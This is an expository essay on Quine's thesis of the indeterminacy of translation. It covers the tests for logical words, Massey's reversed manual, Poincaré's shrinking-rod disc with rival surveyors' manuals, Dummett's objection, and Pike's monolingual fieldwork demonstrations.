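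Here too Quine tests only short sentences. Once the linguist has identified "ko", the word can join sentences of any length, and an occasional wrong answer due to confusion doesn't count against the identification. Quine adds that when a construction passes one of the tests, there is nothing more to understand about it. Translating it into English is less exact, because the English words have other uses too. For example, "She fell ill and went home" suggests an order of events, and "or" often means one or the other but not both.

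### Why nobody comes out accepting "p and not p"

The French philosopher Lucien Lévy-Bruhl once held that some peoples have a "prelogical mentality", though he eventually gave the doctrine up. Quine considered the extreme case, in which a translator reports that a people accept a sentence of the form "p and not p". If the translator has used the tests above, the report can't be right:

1. The speakers assent to the compound, so by the test for conjunction they would assent to "p" and also to "not p".
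2. Since they would assent to "p", by the test for negation they would dissent from "not p".
3. They would therefore both assent to "not p" and dissent from it in the same circumstances.

If speakers do assent to the compound, then the word translated as "and" or the word translated as "not" has failed its test, or the translator has wrongly taken the two occurrences of "p" to mean the same. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski chose the last explanation, varying his translation of a term from place to place so that the islanders he studied would not contradict themselves. Edmund Leach, another anthropologist, protested, but Quine found that no clear rule emerged from their exchange. Quine noted that neither man considered changing the translation of the logical words. He thought this understandable, because giving such common words complicated English equivalents would make translation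 forbiddingly hard.

Ordinary translation already follows this policy. A sensible translator treats "no" and "nada" in the Spanish "No hay nada" as two halves of one negative. Word for word, the sentence is "There isn't nothing", which might seem to mean that there is something. In our own language, when someone answers a question with "Yes and no", we suppose that they took the question in two senses.

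The argument rules out only blunt contradictions built from short sentences. It does not show that everyone is consistent, since a person can say yes to each of ten sentences that can't all be true, and many people do. Because the argument applies to any people, it is not a discovery about how human beings reason. Quine says openly that better translation "imposes our logic upon them".

A harder case is a philosopher who knows English well and deliberately asserts a contradiction. In ordinary logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction. "p and not p" implies "p", which implies "p or q" for any q. It also implies "not p", and "p or q" and "not p" together imply q. To avoid accepting every sentence, she must change some other law, and Quine thinks we would then conclude that she has given "not" or "or" a new meaning. He argues that people learn these words only from the sentences in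 which they occur, and that dropping a logical law unsettles the truth values of so many of those sentences that nothing is left to determine how the word is used.

This is convincing if she changes her verdicts wholesale, but less so if she accepts a contradiction only in a few strange cases, such as "This sentence is false", and otherwise uses "not" like everyone else. Taken strictly, the test for negation fails after a single exception. But a linguist who tolerated no exceptions would rarely identify a word for "not", and one who allows a few has no reason to say that this philosopher means something different by it.

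In his 1968 reply to the philosopher Barry Stroud, Quine said that his rule for translators, "Save logical truth", covers all of logic, not just the words that have tests. In its weakest form, the rule is that translators must not turn logical truths into falsehoods. He saw it as the clearest case of a general policy of translating what speakers find obvious into what we find obvious. The rule doesn't protect logic from revision in any interesting way. If English speakers one day stopped assenting to a string of sounds that is now a logical truth, we would say that English had changed, and a manual from old English to new would pair that string with a different string.

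Quine also called the rule a convention, because a translator could break it and still fit everything that speakers are disposed to say. This is hard to reconcile with the tests, since a translator who rendered "ko" as "or" would wrongly predict the speaker's answer about the brown rabbit. The remark makes sense for the parts of logic that have no test, but it makes sense for "and" and "not" only if the translator can also choose differently which responses count as yes and no.

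### When the speaker abstains

A speaker who is asked a question can assent, dissent or abstain, but a truth table has only two values. After finishing *Word and Object*, Quine saw that this leaves a gap in his tests. He mentioned the gap in his 1968 reply to Hintikka, and in *The Roots of Reference* (1973) he counted abstention as a verdict alongside assent and dissent.

Suppose a long-eared animal is sitting on the far side of a field. Ana can't tell whether it is a rabbit or a hare, so she abstains on "That's a rabbit" and on "That's a hare". But she says no to "That's a rabbit and that's a hare", since nothing is both. She also can't tell the animal's sex, and so abstains on "That's a rabbit", on "That's a female" and on their conjunction. In both cases she abstains on each part, yet her verdicts on the wholes differ. Her verdicts on "and" sentences follow this pattern:

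| | Second part: yes | Second part: no verdict | Second part: no |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First part: yes** | yes | no verdict | no |
| **First part: no verdict** | no verdict | no verdict *or* no | no |
| **First part: no** | no | no | no |

Alternation has a similar gap. Ana says yes to "That's a rabbit or that's a hare" without being ready to say yes to either part.

The 1960 test for conjunction still holds in this example, because Ana assents to the compound only when she assents to both parts. But other constructions pass it too. Suppose a people have a particle "kan" that works like "ko", except that they dissent from a "kan" sentence only when they are ready to dissent from one of its parts. Faced with the animal across the field, they would abstain on "That's a rabbit kan that's a hare". The linguist can easily tell "kan" from "ko" by speakers' answers, but can't use the test to decide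 which of them is "and". The truth table doesn't help either, because it has no entry for a speaker who can't tell whether the parts are true. The corresponding choice for "or" matters in mathematics, because intuitionists, who reject part of standard logic, accept "p or q" only when they can establish one of the two.

Quine concluded that the translation of truth functions is not completely determinate. He still thought it reasonable to extrapolate and translate the words for them by our own truth functions. He also thought that "and" and "or" can be translated far more determinately than "all" and "some".

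### Why "all", "some" and "same" fail

At first there seems to be a test for "all" as well. Using the affirmative and negative stimulus meanings, Σ⁺ and Σ⁻, we might say that a construction means "All F are G" if a speaker assents to it just when

Σ⁺(F) ⊆ Σ⁺(G) and Σ⁻(G) ⊆ Σ⁻(F)

that is, when everything that would prompt a yes to "F" would prompt a yes to "G", and everything that would prompt a no to "G" would prompt a no to "F". "Rabbit" and "Animal" meet this condition for an ordinary speaker, who also agrees that all rabbits are animals.

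One of Quine's two reasons why the test fails is that it is too strict for the novice with the nickels. The novice assents to "All Indian nickels are buffalo nickels", but the condition does not hold for him, because he would answer the two nickel sentences differently on seeing the trick coin. The condition depends on how he would react to coins that don't exist, while the sentence is only about existing coins.

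The second failure is worse. "Rabbit" has the same stimulus meaning as "Rabbit stage", where a stage is a brief segment of a rabbit's life, because whoever sees one sees the other. By the test, speakers should agree that all rabbits are rabbit stages, but a rabbit lives for years and so is not a stage. A plainer example is "Rabbit's ear". Leaving aside detached ears, whatever prompts a yes to "Rabbit's ear" also prompts a yes to "Rabbit", and whatever prompts a no to "Rabbit" also prompts a no to "Rabbit's ear". By the test, we should then say that all rabbits' ears are rabbits.

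"Some" has the same problem. The corresponding test would be whether at least one stimulation prompts a yes to both sentences. A view of a rabbit in a flower bed prompts a yes to both "Rabbit" and "Flower", even though no rabbit is a flower.

Whether all F are G depends on which objects "F" and "G" are true of, and stimulus meaning does not determine whether the term "rabbit" is true of rabbits, their ears or their stages. The word "same" raises this problem too. If a rabbit hops behind a bush and comes out again, the linguist may want to know whether this is the same gavagai. It is if gavagais are rabbits, but not if they are stages of rabbits. In either case, the speaker says yes to "Gavagai?" both before and after the rabbit goes behind the bush.

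The plural is slightly different, because the one-word sentence "Rabbits" has a stimulus meaning of its own. Speakers assent to it when they see two or more rabbits but not when they see only one, so the linguist can translate the sentence. But the linguist can't learn from this that the ending marks more than one of whatever objects the term is true of. *The Roots of Reference* describes "same", "another" and the plural ending as "inaccessible at the level of observation sentences".

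Quine's test for synonymous terms has the same limit. Two terms are synonymous for a speaker if no stimulation would make her withdraw her assent to "All Fs are Gs and vice versa". The test works in English, but to use it in another language, a translator must first work out how to translate "all" and "are".

The failed condition does pick out another construction, which Quine called "pars". A speaker would assent to a "pars" sentence exactly when the condition holds between the two occasion sentences it joins. "Rabbit's ear pars rabbit" and "Rabbit pars rabbit stage" are then both true. If we read the two words as general terms, "F pars G" says roughly that every F is part of the total mass of Gs, the one scattered object that all the Gs make up. If we read them as names, "a pars b" says roughly that a is part of b. It doesn't matter whether "gavagai" is true of rabbits or of rabbit stages,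 because all the rabbits and all the rabbit stages make up the same mass.

The logic of parts and wholes, which the Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski called mereology, is therefore easier to recognise in a foreign language than the logic of "all" and "some". But Quine warned that the match is poor. Every Indian nickel is part of the total mass of buffalo nickels, and the novice believes this. He would not assent to "Indian nickel pars buffalo nickel", however, because of how he would react to the trick coin.

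### Searching and finding

In *Behavioral Criteria of Radical Translation* (1969, a reprint of the paper Quine answered in 1968), Hintikka proposed to identify "all" and "some" from a wider range of behaviour, thinking of them in terms of searching and finding. Someone who defends "Some rabbit is white" has to look for a white rabbit and produce one, while someone who attacks "Every rabbit is timid" has to look for one that isn't timid. If people treat a sentence as settled when one side's search succeeds, a linguist can tell whether it is a "some" or an "all" sentence by watching whether its defender or its attacker searches and what ends the dispute.

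Quine did not object to using this kind of evidence, and noted that even his own linguist follows the speaker's gaze as it tracks the rabbit. He objected that the game depends on particular instances that a player can specify. On the substitutional reading, "something is F" is true only if some specifiable object is F, while on the objectual reading it is true if any object is F, whether or not the language can single it out. The two readings can differ in truth value when the objects are real numbers. A language has no more expressions than there are whole numbers, and there are more real numbers than whole numbers, so some real numbers have no name or description. If only those were F, the sentence would be true on the objectual reading and false on the substitutional one, and a player could search forever without producing an example.

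Hintikka wanted to settle the translation of "some" to compare what speakers of different languages take to exist. Quine replied that only the objectual reading is relevant to that comparison. He added that the substitutional reading needs no game, because a linguist can already test it much as one tests "and" and "or". Just as a speaker may assent to an "or" sentence but to neither of its parts, he may assent to a "some" sentence but abstain on every instance. For example, someone may be sure that there is a spy on the staff but never be ready to name one, so he would have nobody to produce in Hintikka's game.

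The point about real numbers seems not to apply to rabbits, which a player can produce by pointing, without a name. A defender of the game could say that finding a rabbit brings in the rabbit itself. But a player who holds up a rabbit also holds up its ears and its present stage, and the other players will be satisfied whichever of these "gavagai" is true of. A linguist may well learn from the game that a construction has to do with producing examples, but not what they are examples of, which is also why the test for "all" failed.

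### Massey's reversed manual

All of these tests require the linguist to know which response means yes. In *Indeterminacy and Assertion*, the American philosopher Gerald Massey worked out what happens if the linguist swaps "yes" and "no". His "dual manual" also swaps "and" with "or", "all" with "some", and "necessarily" with "possibly". It leaves "not" unchanged and replaces each predicate with its negation, so that "vegetarian" becomes "non-vegetarian".

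This manual translates each sentence as its contradictory, so "All rabbits are vegetarians" becomes "Some rabbits are non-vegetarians". To compensate, Massey's translator also takes speakers to be denying what they appear to assert. On this interpretation, someone who seems to assert that all rabbits are vegetarians is denying that some aren't, which amounts to the same thing.

Applied to the language with "Gavagai", "ko", "Evet" (yes) and "Yok" (no), the two manuals look like this:

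| | Ordinary manual | Reversed manual |
|---|---|---|
| "Gavagai" | There's a rabbit | There's no rabbit |
| "Evet" | yes | no |
| "Yok" | no | yes |
| "ko" | and | or |
| Remarks that speakers volunteer | assertions | denials |

The linguist can't use Quine's tests to choose between the ordinary manual and the one that reverses assent and dissent. Quine's test for alternation is his test for conjunction with "assent" changed to "dissent" in both places, so swapping the two turns a particle that passes one test into a particle that passes the other. The swap leaves the test for negation unchanged. Repeating a speaker's own remark doesn't help either. When a speaker has just volunteered "Gavagai" and the linguist repeats it, she answers "Evet". On the ordinary manual she is agreeing with what she has just asserted, and on the reversed one she is again rejecting what she has just denied.

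This goes further than the choice between rabbits and rabbit stages, which doesn't affect the translation of "Gavagai" as a whole sentence. One manual now translates "Gavagai" as "There's a rabbit" and the other as "There's no rabbit". If both are acceptable, even observation sentences have contradictory translations. Massey criticised Quine for sometimes writing as though the difference between asserting and denying were more determinate than the meanings of sentences. Quine's concession to Hintikka about the signs of assent had already partly met this criticism, though he showed no sign of expecting a rival manual as thorough as Massey's.

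Robert Kirk objected that Massey's manuals do not illustrate Quine's thesis. Hitchcock defended the manuals in *Massey and Kirk on the Indeterminacy of Translation* (1992). *Permutation or Translation* (1995) used the dispute to argue that Quine's chapter contains two very different versions of the thesis.

If Massey is right, "Evet" counts as a yes only because the translator decides to treat volunteered remarks as things the speaker puts forward as true, not because of anything in the speaker's pattern of answers. All later translations, including that of "ko" as "and", are determinate only given this decision. In *Metasemantic Relationism*, Yalcin (2021) starts from the same symmetry. He imagines a language in which people express what they take to be false, and asks why our languages are not like that. He writes that if Massey and the philosopher David Lewis are right, the question rests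 in a sense on a mistake, because English fits either description.

*Indeterminacy and Assertion* gives a different answer, using an analogy with chess. We say that a player wins by checkmating the opponent and that both players try to win. We could instead say that the player who is checkmated wins and that both players try to lose. Every move fits both descriptions, but it would be odd to conclude that there is no fact about which game they are playing. "Winning" is a word for whatever players of a game are trying to do, and in the second description it means something else. Similarly, the paper argues, asserting is behaviour we can recognise directly, and we understand truth through it. If people openly "denied" things in exactly the way we assert them, they would be asserting.

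This reply depends on explaining truth in terms of assertion, whereas many philosophers would explain assertion in terms of truth. The paper admits that its argument alone does not establish its order of explanation. But the reply has some force even for someone who is neutral about that order. A hunter who hears "Gavagai" fetches his bow. On one manual, the speaker has told him that there is a rabbit, and on the other, the speaker has denied that there is no rabbit. Either gives him the same reason to go. The manuals translate the sentence itself differently, but on both of them a speaker who volunteers it conveys the same thing.

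Massey claimed that such reversals happen. His main example was a special language that Walbiri men in central Australia speak during initiation, in which they replace words with their opposites. *Indeterminacy and Assertion* checked this against his source, a 1971 paper by the linguist Kenneth Hale, and found hardly any support for it. Speakers swap a word for a near neighbour, such as one kind of large kangaroo for another, rather than for its complement. There is no evidence that they swap "and" with "or", and their commands are still commands. A complete reversal would also sound exactly like ordinary Walbiri, so it would be useless as a special language.

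The same paper concedes in a note that assent and dissent, unlike assertion and denial, seem to be on an equal footing. A linguist who only asked questions and recorded two kinds of answer could not tell which was assent and which was dissent. The linguist can tell them apart by listening to what speakers say unprompted, because speakers hardly ever volunteer sentences they would dissent from.

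## Theoretical sentences and rival translation manuals

Once the linguist has translated the observation sentences and a few logical words, asking for verdicts can settle little more. In *Word and Object*, Quine lists what this method can achieve:

1. The linguist can translate observation sentences. The translations may be wrong, but only as any generalisation from samples may be.
2. The linguist can translate truth functions such as "not" and "and", apart from the gap that Quine later found when speakers abstain.
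3. The linguist can recognise stimulus-analytic sentences, to which a speaker would assent after any stimulation that left her able to answer. The linguist can also recognise the opposite kind, from which she would always dissent.
4. The linguist can find out whether two occasion sentences have the same stimulus meaning for one speaker, even if they are as far from observation as "Bachelor". This does not translate either of them.

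The linguist cannot learn what a sentence means from the third result, because people can hold to an ordinary fact as firmly as to "2 + 2 = 4". The fourth becomes unnecessary once the linguist is bilingual and can translate all occasion sentences.

### How translators go beyond the list

The linguist goes further by using analytical hypotheses, his guesses about which English words and constructions correspond to the foreign ones. He usually starts with a native sentence he has already matched to an English one, then pairs part of the native sentence with an English word that seems to play the same role.

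Suppose speakers assent to "Gavagai tem" only when the rabbit in view is asleep. The linguist takes "tem" to mean "asleep". Later he hears "Bolu tem". He has already guessed that "bolu" means "the ancestors", so he writes "The ancestors are asleep". Another linguist, who thinks "tem" means something more like "at rest", writes "The ancestors are at peace". Speakers assent to "Bolu tem" whatever is in view, so no scene is evidence for one translation over the other.

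The four results limit these guesses. A manual should keep the translations of observation sentences and truth functions that the linguist already has. It should translate stimulus-analytic sentences into stimulus-analytic sentences, and two sentences with the same stimulus meaning for a native speaker into two with the same stimulus meaning for an English speaker. Quine allows exceptions where they make the manual much simpler. For example, a linguist might translate a sentence that no one in the community would ever give up as "All rabbits are men reincarnate", which English speakers do not accept. Quine calls this a bold departure, and thinks that the stranger people's beliefs would be if a manual were right, the more we should suspect the manual.

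The finished manual gives an English translation for every native sentence, including the infinitely many that nobody has uttered. Most of these translations rest on the analytical hypotheses alone. Quine argues that their apparent success is not evidence for them, because nothing could count as their failure.

Translating a sentence correctly does not settle what its terms refer to, as the choice between rabbits and rabbit stages showed. The linguist can ask whether this is the same gavagai as before only after translating some native construction as "is the same as". If he instead translates it as "is a stage of the same animal as", the same answers imply that gavagais are stages. In *Word and Object*, Quine expected such choices to produce conflicting translations of some longer sentences too. Ten years later, in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, Quine (1970) complained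 that readers had mistaken the gavagai example for the basis of his thesis. He said that it illustrated only the uncertainty of terms and that his main argument started from physical theory.

Quine called the argument from terms "pressing from below" and the argument from theory "pressing from above". The logician Gilbert Harman had given an example of pressing from below in which the truth value of a whole sentence changes. Mathematicians can define each whole number as the set of all smaller ones, so that 5 is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, or as the set containing just the number before it, so that 5 is {4}. The sentence "3 ∈ 5" (3 is a member of 5) is true on the first definition and false on the second. But nobody used this sentence before such definitions existed, so a translator had no established use to get right or wrong. The argument from above concerns sentences that scientists do use.

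### What a theory predicts

Quine needed a way to say when two theories make the same predictions. In *Pursuit of Truth*, he connects theory with observation through observation categoricals, which join two observation sentences in the form "Whenever this, that", as in "When the sun comes up, the birds sing". The parts are occasion sentences, but the whole is a standing sentence, so a theory can imply it. One sunrise without birdsong refutes the example, but no number of confirming cases proves it. Some observation categoricals also require both parts to be about the same thing. "When a willow grows at the water's edge, it leans over the water" is false if a willow at the edge leans away, even if another one nearby leans over.

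The willow example also shows why theoretical sentences are tested together against observation. Suppose someone conjectures that a willow's root feeds mainly its own side of the tree. This implies nothing about which way the tree leans until we add, among other things, that roots get more nourishment from wetter ground and that nourishment makes branches grow. If a willow leans away from the stream, at least one of these sentences is false, but the observation does not show which.

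An observation categorical is analytic for a speaker if whatever prompts her to say yes to the first part also prompts her to say yes to the second, as in "Robins are birds". Otherwise it is synthetic. The empirical content of a theory T, for that speaker, is the set

C(T) = {*c* : *c* is a synthetic observation categorical and T implies *c*}

together with any categoricals whose parts have the same stimulus meanings as the parts of those in the set. Two theories are empirically equivalent for her if they have the same empirical content, and for a community if they are equivalent for every member.

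Quine admitted that a scientific theory may not strictly imply any observation categorical if it relies on sentences that are true only when other things are equal. "Sodium chloride dissolves in water" is such a sentence, and nobody can list all the other things that must be equal. For these theories he used a looser notion of equivalence, under which two theories are equivalent if any observation that counts for or against one counts equally for or against the other.

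A translation manual must preserve more than structure. *On Empirical Equivalence and Duality* (De Haro, 2020) compares a version of Quine's criterion for empirical equivalence from the 1970s with one from Bas van Fraassen. Quine required two theories to imply the same observation sentences, while van Fraassen required only that the observable parts of their models have the same structure. De Haro's example is a standard model of magnetism, a grid of tiny magnets, in which a mathematical rule pairs quantities at a high temperature with quantities at a low one. On De Haro's reading, the hot and cold descriptions are equivalent by van Fraassen's criterion but not by Quine's, unless we reinterpret one of them. A translator needs Quine's stricter criterion, because a manual that swapped "hot" and "cold" would fail when the linguist asked a speaker whether a fire was hot.

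### The argument from theory

Quine's argument asks us to imagine translating a foreign physicist. In outline, it runs:

1. Theoretical sentences imply observation categoricals only jointly, so a typical theoretical sentence has no empirical content of its own.
2. Two conflicting theories can have the same empirical content. All possible observations would then leave both standing.
3. Speakers' dispositions to behave in observable circumstances are all that fixes what their sentences mean.
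4. Two manuals can therefore agree on every observation sentence, fit all these dispositions, and still turn the foreigner's theory into two conflicting English theories.
5. Neither manual is then right to the exclusion of the other.

Quine's phrase "all possible observations" includes more than people will ever observe. He attaches every date and place to every observation sentence, whether or not anyone was there to look. Some of the resulting sentences are true and others false. The second premise is that even a complete list of the true ones is compatible with conflicting theories A and B. We might adopt A ourselves and still be free to translate the foreigner as believing either A or B.

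The fourth step does not follow from the first three as directly as this suggests. The second premise gives us rival theories, but the argument requires rival translation manuals. A manual has to make sense of which theoretical sentences the foreigner accepts, which he rejects and which he infers from others. Theory B might fit every observation and still have a structure so unlike that of the foreigner's talk that we could attribute it to him only by translating each sentence in a different, contrived way.

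Quine recognised this and distinguished three cases. One theory may give shorter and more direct translations than the other, which is a reason to choose it. Both may require hopelessly cumbersome translations, and then we might conclude that the foreigner holds some other theory, or none that makes sense. Or each may need moderately roundabout translations in a few places, which differ between the two. The manuals are about equally good only in the third case, and Quine thought we would then simply keep the one we found first. The argument therefore needs an example of the third kind.

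### Poincaré's disc

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré described a world that two conflicting theories fit equally well. Quine uses this example in *Pursuit of Truth* but gives no formula. A two-dimensional version, on a disc of radius R, keeps the calculations short.

On the first account, the world is bounded, and everything in it shrinks as it moves away from the centre. A rod at distance *r* from the centre has

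1 − *r*²/R²

times the length it would have at the centre. At *r* = 0.9R, this is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the rod has shrunk to less than a fifth of its central length. Poincaré supposed that the world was hottest at the centre and that all bodies contracted alike in the cold. The inhabitants shrink along with their rods and everything else, so comparing a rod with something beside it never reveals a change. Light also has to bend in a matching way, or they could detect the shrinking by sight.

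On the second account, rods keep their length wherever people carry them, light travels straight, and the world has no boundary.

Suppose that a rod at the centre is R/1000 long. An inhabitant lays such rods end to end from the centre outwards. On the bounded account, each rod covers less ground than the one before, and adding up the pieces gives 500 × ln[(R + *r*)/(R − *r*)] rods between the centre and distance *r*:

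| Distance from centre on the bounded account | Rod's length compared with its length at the centre | Rods laid so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5R | 0.75 | 549 |
| 0.9R | 0.19 | 1,472 |
| 0.99R | 0.02 | 2,647 |
| 0.999R | 0.002 | 3,800 |

The number grows without limit as *r* approaches R, so nobody ever reaches the edge, and on the unbounded account there is no edge.

The inhabitants could also measure a circle. If its radius measures 1,472 rods, they need about 29,760 rods to go round it, whereas Euclid's geometry, with rigid rods, would give about 9,250. Both accounts predict the higher count. On the bounded account, Euclid is right and the extra rods fit because they have shrunk. On the unbounded account, the rods are rigid and Euclid is wrong, because space has the geometry that the Russian mathematician Nikolai Lobachevsky worked out, in which large circles are longer than Euclid allows.

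Quine describes the unbounded alternative as our common-sense view of infinite space and rigid bodies. Under this law of shrinking, though, people have to give up one part of common sense, either rigid rods or Euclidean geometry.

### Two manuals for the surveyors

An imagined people of surveyors start their surveys from a stone they call "omu" and have two words, "lun" and "siv", for the size of things. Two linguists translate their language and agree on every observation sentence, such as the one the surveyors assent to when two rods side by side match.

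The first linguist translates "lun" as "length" and "siv" as "map size", by which she means the size a thing would have on a disc-shaped map with the stone at its centre. The second translates "siv" as "length" and "lun" as "local measure", by which he means how a thing compares with a standard rod laid beside it. He also translates "omu" as "the centre of space".

| Surveyors' sentence | First manual | Second manual |
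|---|---|---|
| "A rod keeps its lun on any journey" | A rod keeps its length on any journey | A rod keeps its local measure on any journey |
| "A rod loses siv as it leaves omu" | A rod loses map size as it leaves the stone | A rod shrinks as it leaves the centre of space |
| "Lun has no limit, but siv has" | Distances have no limit, but map distances have | Local measures have no limit, but distances have |

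According to the first manual, the surveyors believe in rigid rods and unbounded space, while according to the second they believe in shrinking rods and a bounded world. Each manual needs a roundabout phrase where the other has a plain word, so the example fits Quine's third case. The example is only a fragment, and a complete manual would have to treat speed, area, density and much else in the same way.

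The linguists might try to settle the matter by asking whether lun or siv is a thing's real size. Quine points out that they would have to ask in the foreigner's language, and each linguist can interpret the question to fit their own manual. Suppose the surveyors answer "Siv is tob". The second linguist translates "tob" as "real", but the first translates it as "the one to use in surveys", so the answer fits both manuals.

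The first linguist will find this harder if "tob" also occurs in observation sentences. Perhaps the surveyors call a live rabbit "tob" and a papier-mâché one "not tob". She must then translate "tob" as "real" for rabbits and as something else for siv. Analytical hypotheses may give a word different translations in different contexts, so her manual is still possible but now clumsier than the second. Quine would say that she has found a practical reason to prefer the second manual, not a fact that makes hers wrong. When readers proposed ingenious tests to settle what "gavagai" refers to, he denied that there was any real issue over whether a test settles the choice or only helps us make it.

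### Whether the manuals differ only in wording

Some apparent conflicts between theories are plainly verbal. Quine's example is two geometries for the surface of a sphere, one saying that straight lines always meet and the other that a sphere has no straight lines. The disagreement disappears once we realise that "straight line" in the first means what "great circle" means in the second, which is a circle that divides the sphere in half, like the equator.

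Much the same seems true of the surveyors. A fixed rule turns one linguist's translations into the other's by replacing "length" with "local measure" and "map size" with "length" wherever they occur. Someone could learn the rule in a minute and follow both linguists without thinking that they disagreed about the surveyors.

Quine thought that the two accounts of the disc differ more deeply, because the bounded one needs the term "centre of space" and the unbounded one has nothing corresponding to it. One place is special on the bounded account, although no measurement could reveal which, whereas all places are alike on the unbounded one.

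This difference could show up in how the surveyors talk. Suppose a second village starts its surveys from its own stone and calls that stone "omu". If the villages agree that each has its own omu, the first manual is more natural, since two maps can have two centres. The second is more natural if they insist that only one stone can be omu and argue about which. So the manuals are about equally good only if the surveyors' use of "omu" does not strongly favour either one.

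In 1974 the British philosopher Michael Dummett used the verbal reading to object to the second premise. He doubted that two theories could agree on every possible observation and still really conflict. People who discovered that their theories agreed in this way would have good reason to conclude that they had been using some theoretical words in different senses. If so, the argument has no rival theories to start from.

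Quine eventually accepted a large part of this. In *Pursuit of Truth* he adopts a device Davidson had shown him. If one theory affirms a sentence that an empirically equivalent theory denies, the sentence must contain a theoretical term that observation does not firmly fix. Spelling the term differently in the two theories, say as "length₁" and "length₂", removes the contradiction. Quine went back and forth for years over whether to call both such theories true, and he concluded that the issue was "a question of words".

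In 1960 Quine had also considered the objection that two manuals which fit all the same behaviour are equivalent as wholes, and appear to conflict only when we compare single sentences out of context. He calls this "fair enough", apart from its casual talk of meaning. But translators work sentence by sentence, and people think of each sentence as having a meaning of its own. If translation preserves the surveyors' theory only as a whole, then "A rod keeps its lun on any journey" has no meaning of its own to preserve.

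Dummett's objection therefore damages Quine's 1960 version of the thesis more than the version in *Pursuit of Truth*. In 1960 Quine said that rival manuals could give incompatible translations of the same sentence, even translations with opposite truth values. If the incompatibility is verbal, that claim is much less striking. *Pursuit of Truth* claims that a translator can't switch between the manuals from one sentence to the next without incoherence. The surveyors' manuals support this claim. If we take the first sentence in the table from the first manual and the second from the second, we get "A rod keeps its length on any journey. A rod shrinks as it leaves the centre of space." Yet the surveyors accept both of the original sentences without contradicting themselves.

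### Why nobody has produced a complete rival manual

Quine never offered two complete manuals for an actual language. In *Word and Object* he explains that linguists know each language through a single system of translation, built with great labour, and that producing a rival would mean repeating all that work without the usual help from interpreters. In *Pursuit of Truth* he adds that nobody will successfully carry out a radical translation of the same language twice. Severo and da Silva (2025), in *Indícios empíricos de indeterminação da tradução em estudos etnográficos brasileiros*, observe that his reasons for the indeterminacy thesis remained abstract and theoretical.

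Quine thought that linguists' working habits would hide any rival manuals. Linguists prefer to match short expressions with short ones, and they avoid attributing strange beliefs to people. They also have to cover infinitely many sentences with a limited set of rules, and their early choices restrict later ones. Two linguists with the same habits would probably produce similar manuals even if the evidence allowed very different ones.

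This explains why the lack of examples does not refute the thesis, but gives no reason to believe it. Quine nevertheless wrote that there could be "no doubt" that rival manuals were possible. For support he later cited Edwin Levy's *Competing Radical Translations* (1970), which builds artificial examples from unusual geometries. He was less impressed by Massey's reversed manual, because it treats the remarks that speakers volunteer as denials.

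Geometrical examples such as the surveyors' manuals are easy to construct because a fixed rule converts one manual into the other, and one could extend the rule to all the surveyors' physics. But the rule also makes the difference between the manuals look merely verbal. A rival manual that no rule could convert into the original would be a better example, but nobody has shown how to build one.

### Whether the argument undermines stimulus meaning

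Quine's argument begins by matching the stimulus meanings of observation sentences. In *The bifurcation of scientific theories and indeterminacy of translation* (1975), Hockney claims that the argument implies that the concept of stimulus meaning is empty. Hockney also claims that the thesis is inconsistent with Quine's realism.

To state a sentence's stimulus meaning for a speaker, we have to say which receptors would fire in various circumstances and how she would then answer. Such claims go far beyond anything people have observed and belong to physiology and psychology, which are theories like any others. The charge about stimulus meaning can then be argued from the premise that rival theories in these fields, too, can fit all possible observations. If they can, a rival physiology might assign "Gavagai" a different stimulus meaning, and there would be no more fact about stimulus meanings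 than about the translation of "lun".

Quine can use his reply to Chomsky, who thought indeterminacy was only the underdetermination that every science faces. Once we have settled on a physics, stimulus meanings are settled too, but the translation of "lun" remains open. This reply saves the concept of stimulus meaning but makes it depend on a theory we adopted without conclusive evidence.

Yoes sets out the complaint that we could adopt a theory of meaning in the same way. Science needs theoretical terms, so "meaning" and "synonymous" could be theoretical terms in a theory of language, judged by how well the whole theory works. Quine seems badly placed to object, since he had argued that theoretical sentences do not need observable consequences of their own. He could again reply that rival theories of meaning would be compatible with the same physics, but that counts against them only if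 the third premise is true. According to the complaint Yoes reports, indeterminacy is hardly surprising once we assume behaviourism.

B. M. Humphries, in a paper printed just before Quine's in the same journal, raised another problem about stimulus meaning. Someone who adopts a theory that there are no rabbits will presumably stop saying yes to "Rabbit?". This changes the stimulus meaning of "Rabbit" for that person, and the old and new theories no longer agree on every observation sentence. One answer uses Quine's distinction between taking an observation sentence as a whole and taking it word by word. We still say "The sun is rising", although we believe the earth is turning. If people likewise kept using "Rabbit", its stimulus meaning could stay the same.

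### How far the indeterminacy reaches

Quine addressed his 1970 argument to readers who already accepted that conflicting physical theories can fit all possible observations. How much indeterminacy they had to accept depended on how much of physics they thought observation left open. Someone who thought it left open only the most speculative physics had to accept indeterminacy only in translating that physics. Quine himself thought observation also left open the ordinary traits of ordinary bodies. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* agrees that indeterminacy comes in degrees, but suggests that the degree is probably not very high.

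In the surveyors' world, the two manuals would differ even on ordinary remarks. If someone has carried a rod outwards overnight, the surveyors will say that it has the same lun as yesterday. The first manual translates this as "The rod is as long as it was yesterday", but according to the second, the rod has shrunk. Both linguists still give the same translation when two rods lie side by side and a surveyor remarks that they match.

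## Evidence from fieldwork and from words for what people perceive

Quine calls the uncertainty in translating observation sentences, such as a surveyor's remark that two rods match, "the normal inductive one". If he is right, people who have learned languages without interpreters should show how well this induction works. Quine refers readers interested in their techniques to the American linguist Kenneth Pike.

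### Pike's demonstrations

In 1936 Pike was teaching phonetics at a training camp in Arkansas when a student asked what would happen if they had no translation to work from. She spoke Dutch, so he showed her by starting to analyse Dutch with her as the speaker. He later gave such demonstrations around the world. Pike (1996) describes their timetable in *On Planning for a Monolingual Demonstration*. He first tells the audience his plan while the speaker waits outside. He then spends about twenty minutes getting words and sentences from the speaker without using any translation, and another fifteen or twenty explaining what he thinks they mean and how the language works. Finally, the speaker tells everyone what the words and sentences actually meant.

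Thomas (2020), in *The monolingual approach in American linguistic fieldwork*, describes a demonstration by Pike, filmed at the University of Michigan in 1977. Pike greets the speaker in Mixtec, a Mexican language the speaker does not know. He holds up an object, repeats the speaker's answer, and writes it on a whiteboard with a guess at its meaning. After the first few objects he stops using Mixtec and relies on an expectant gesture. He goes on to colours, numbers and possessives, and acts out "I hit you" and "The stick falls" to get verbs. At the end he goes through the list in English with the speaker, whose language turns out to be Javanese.

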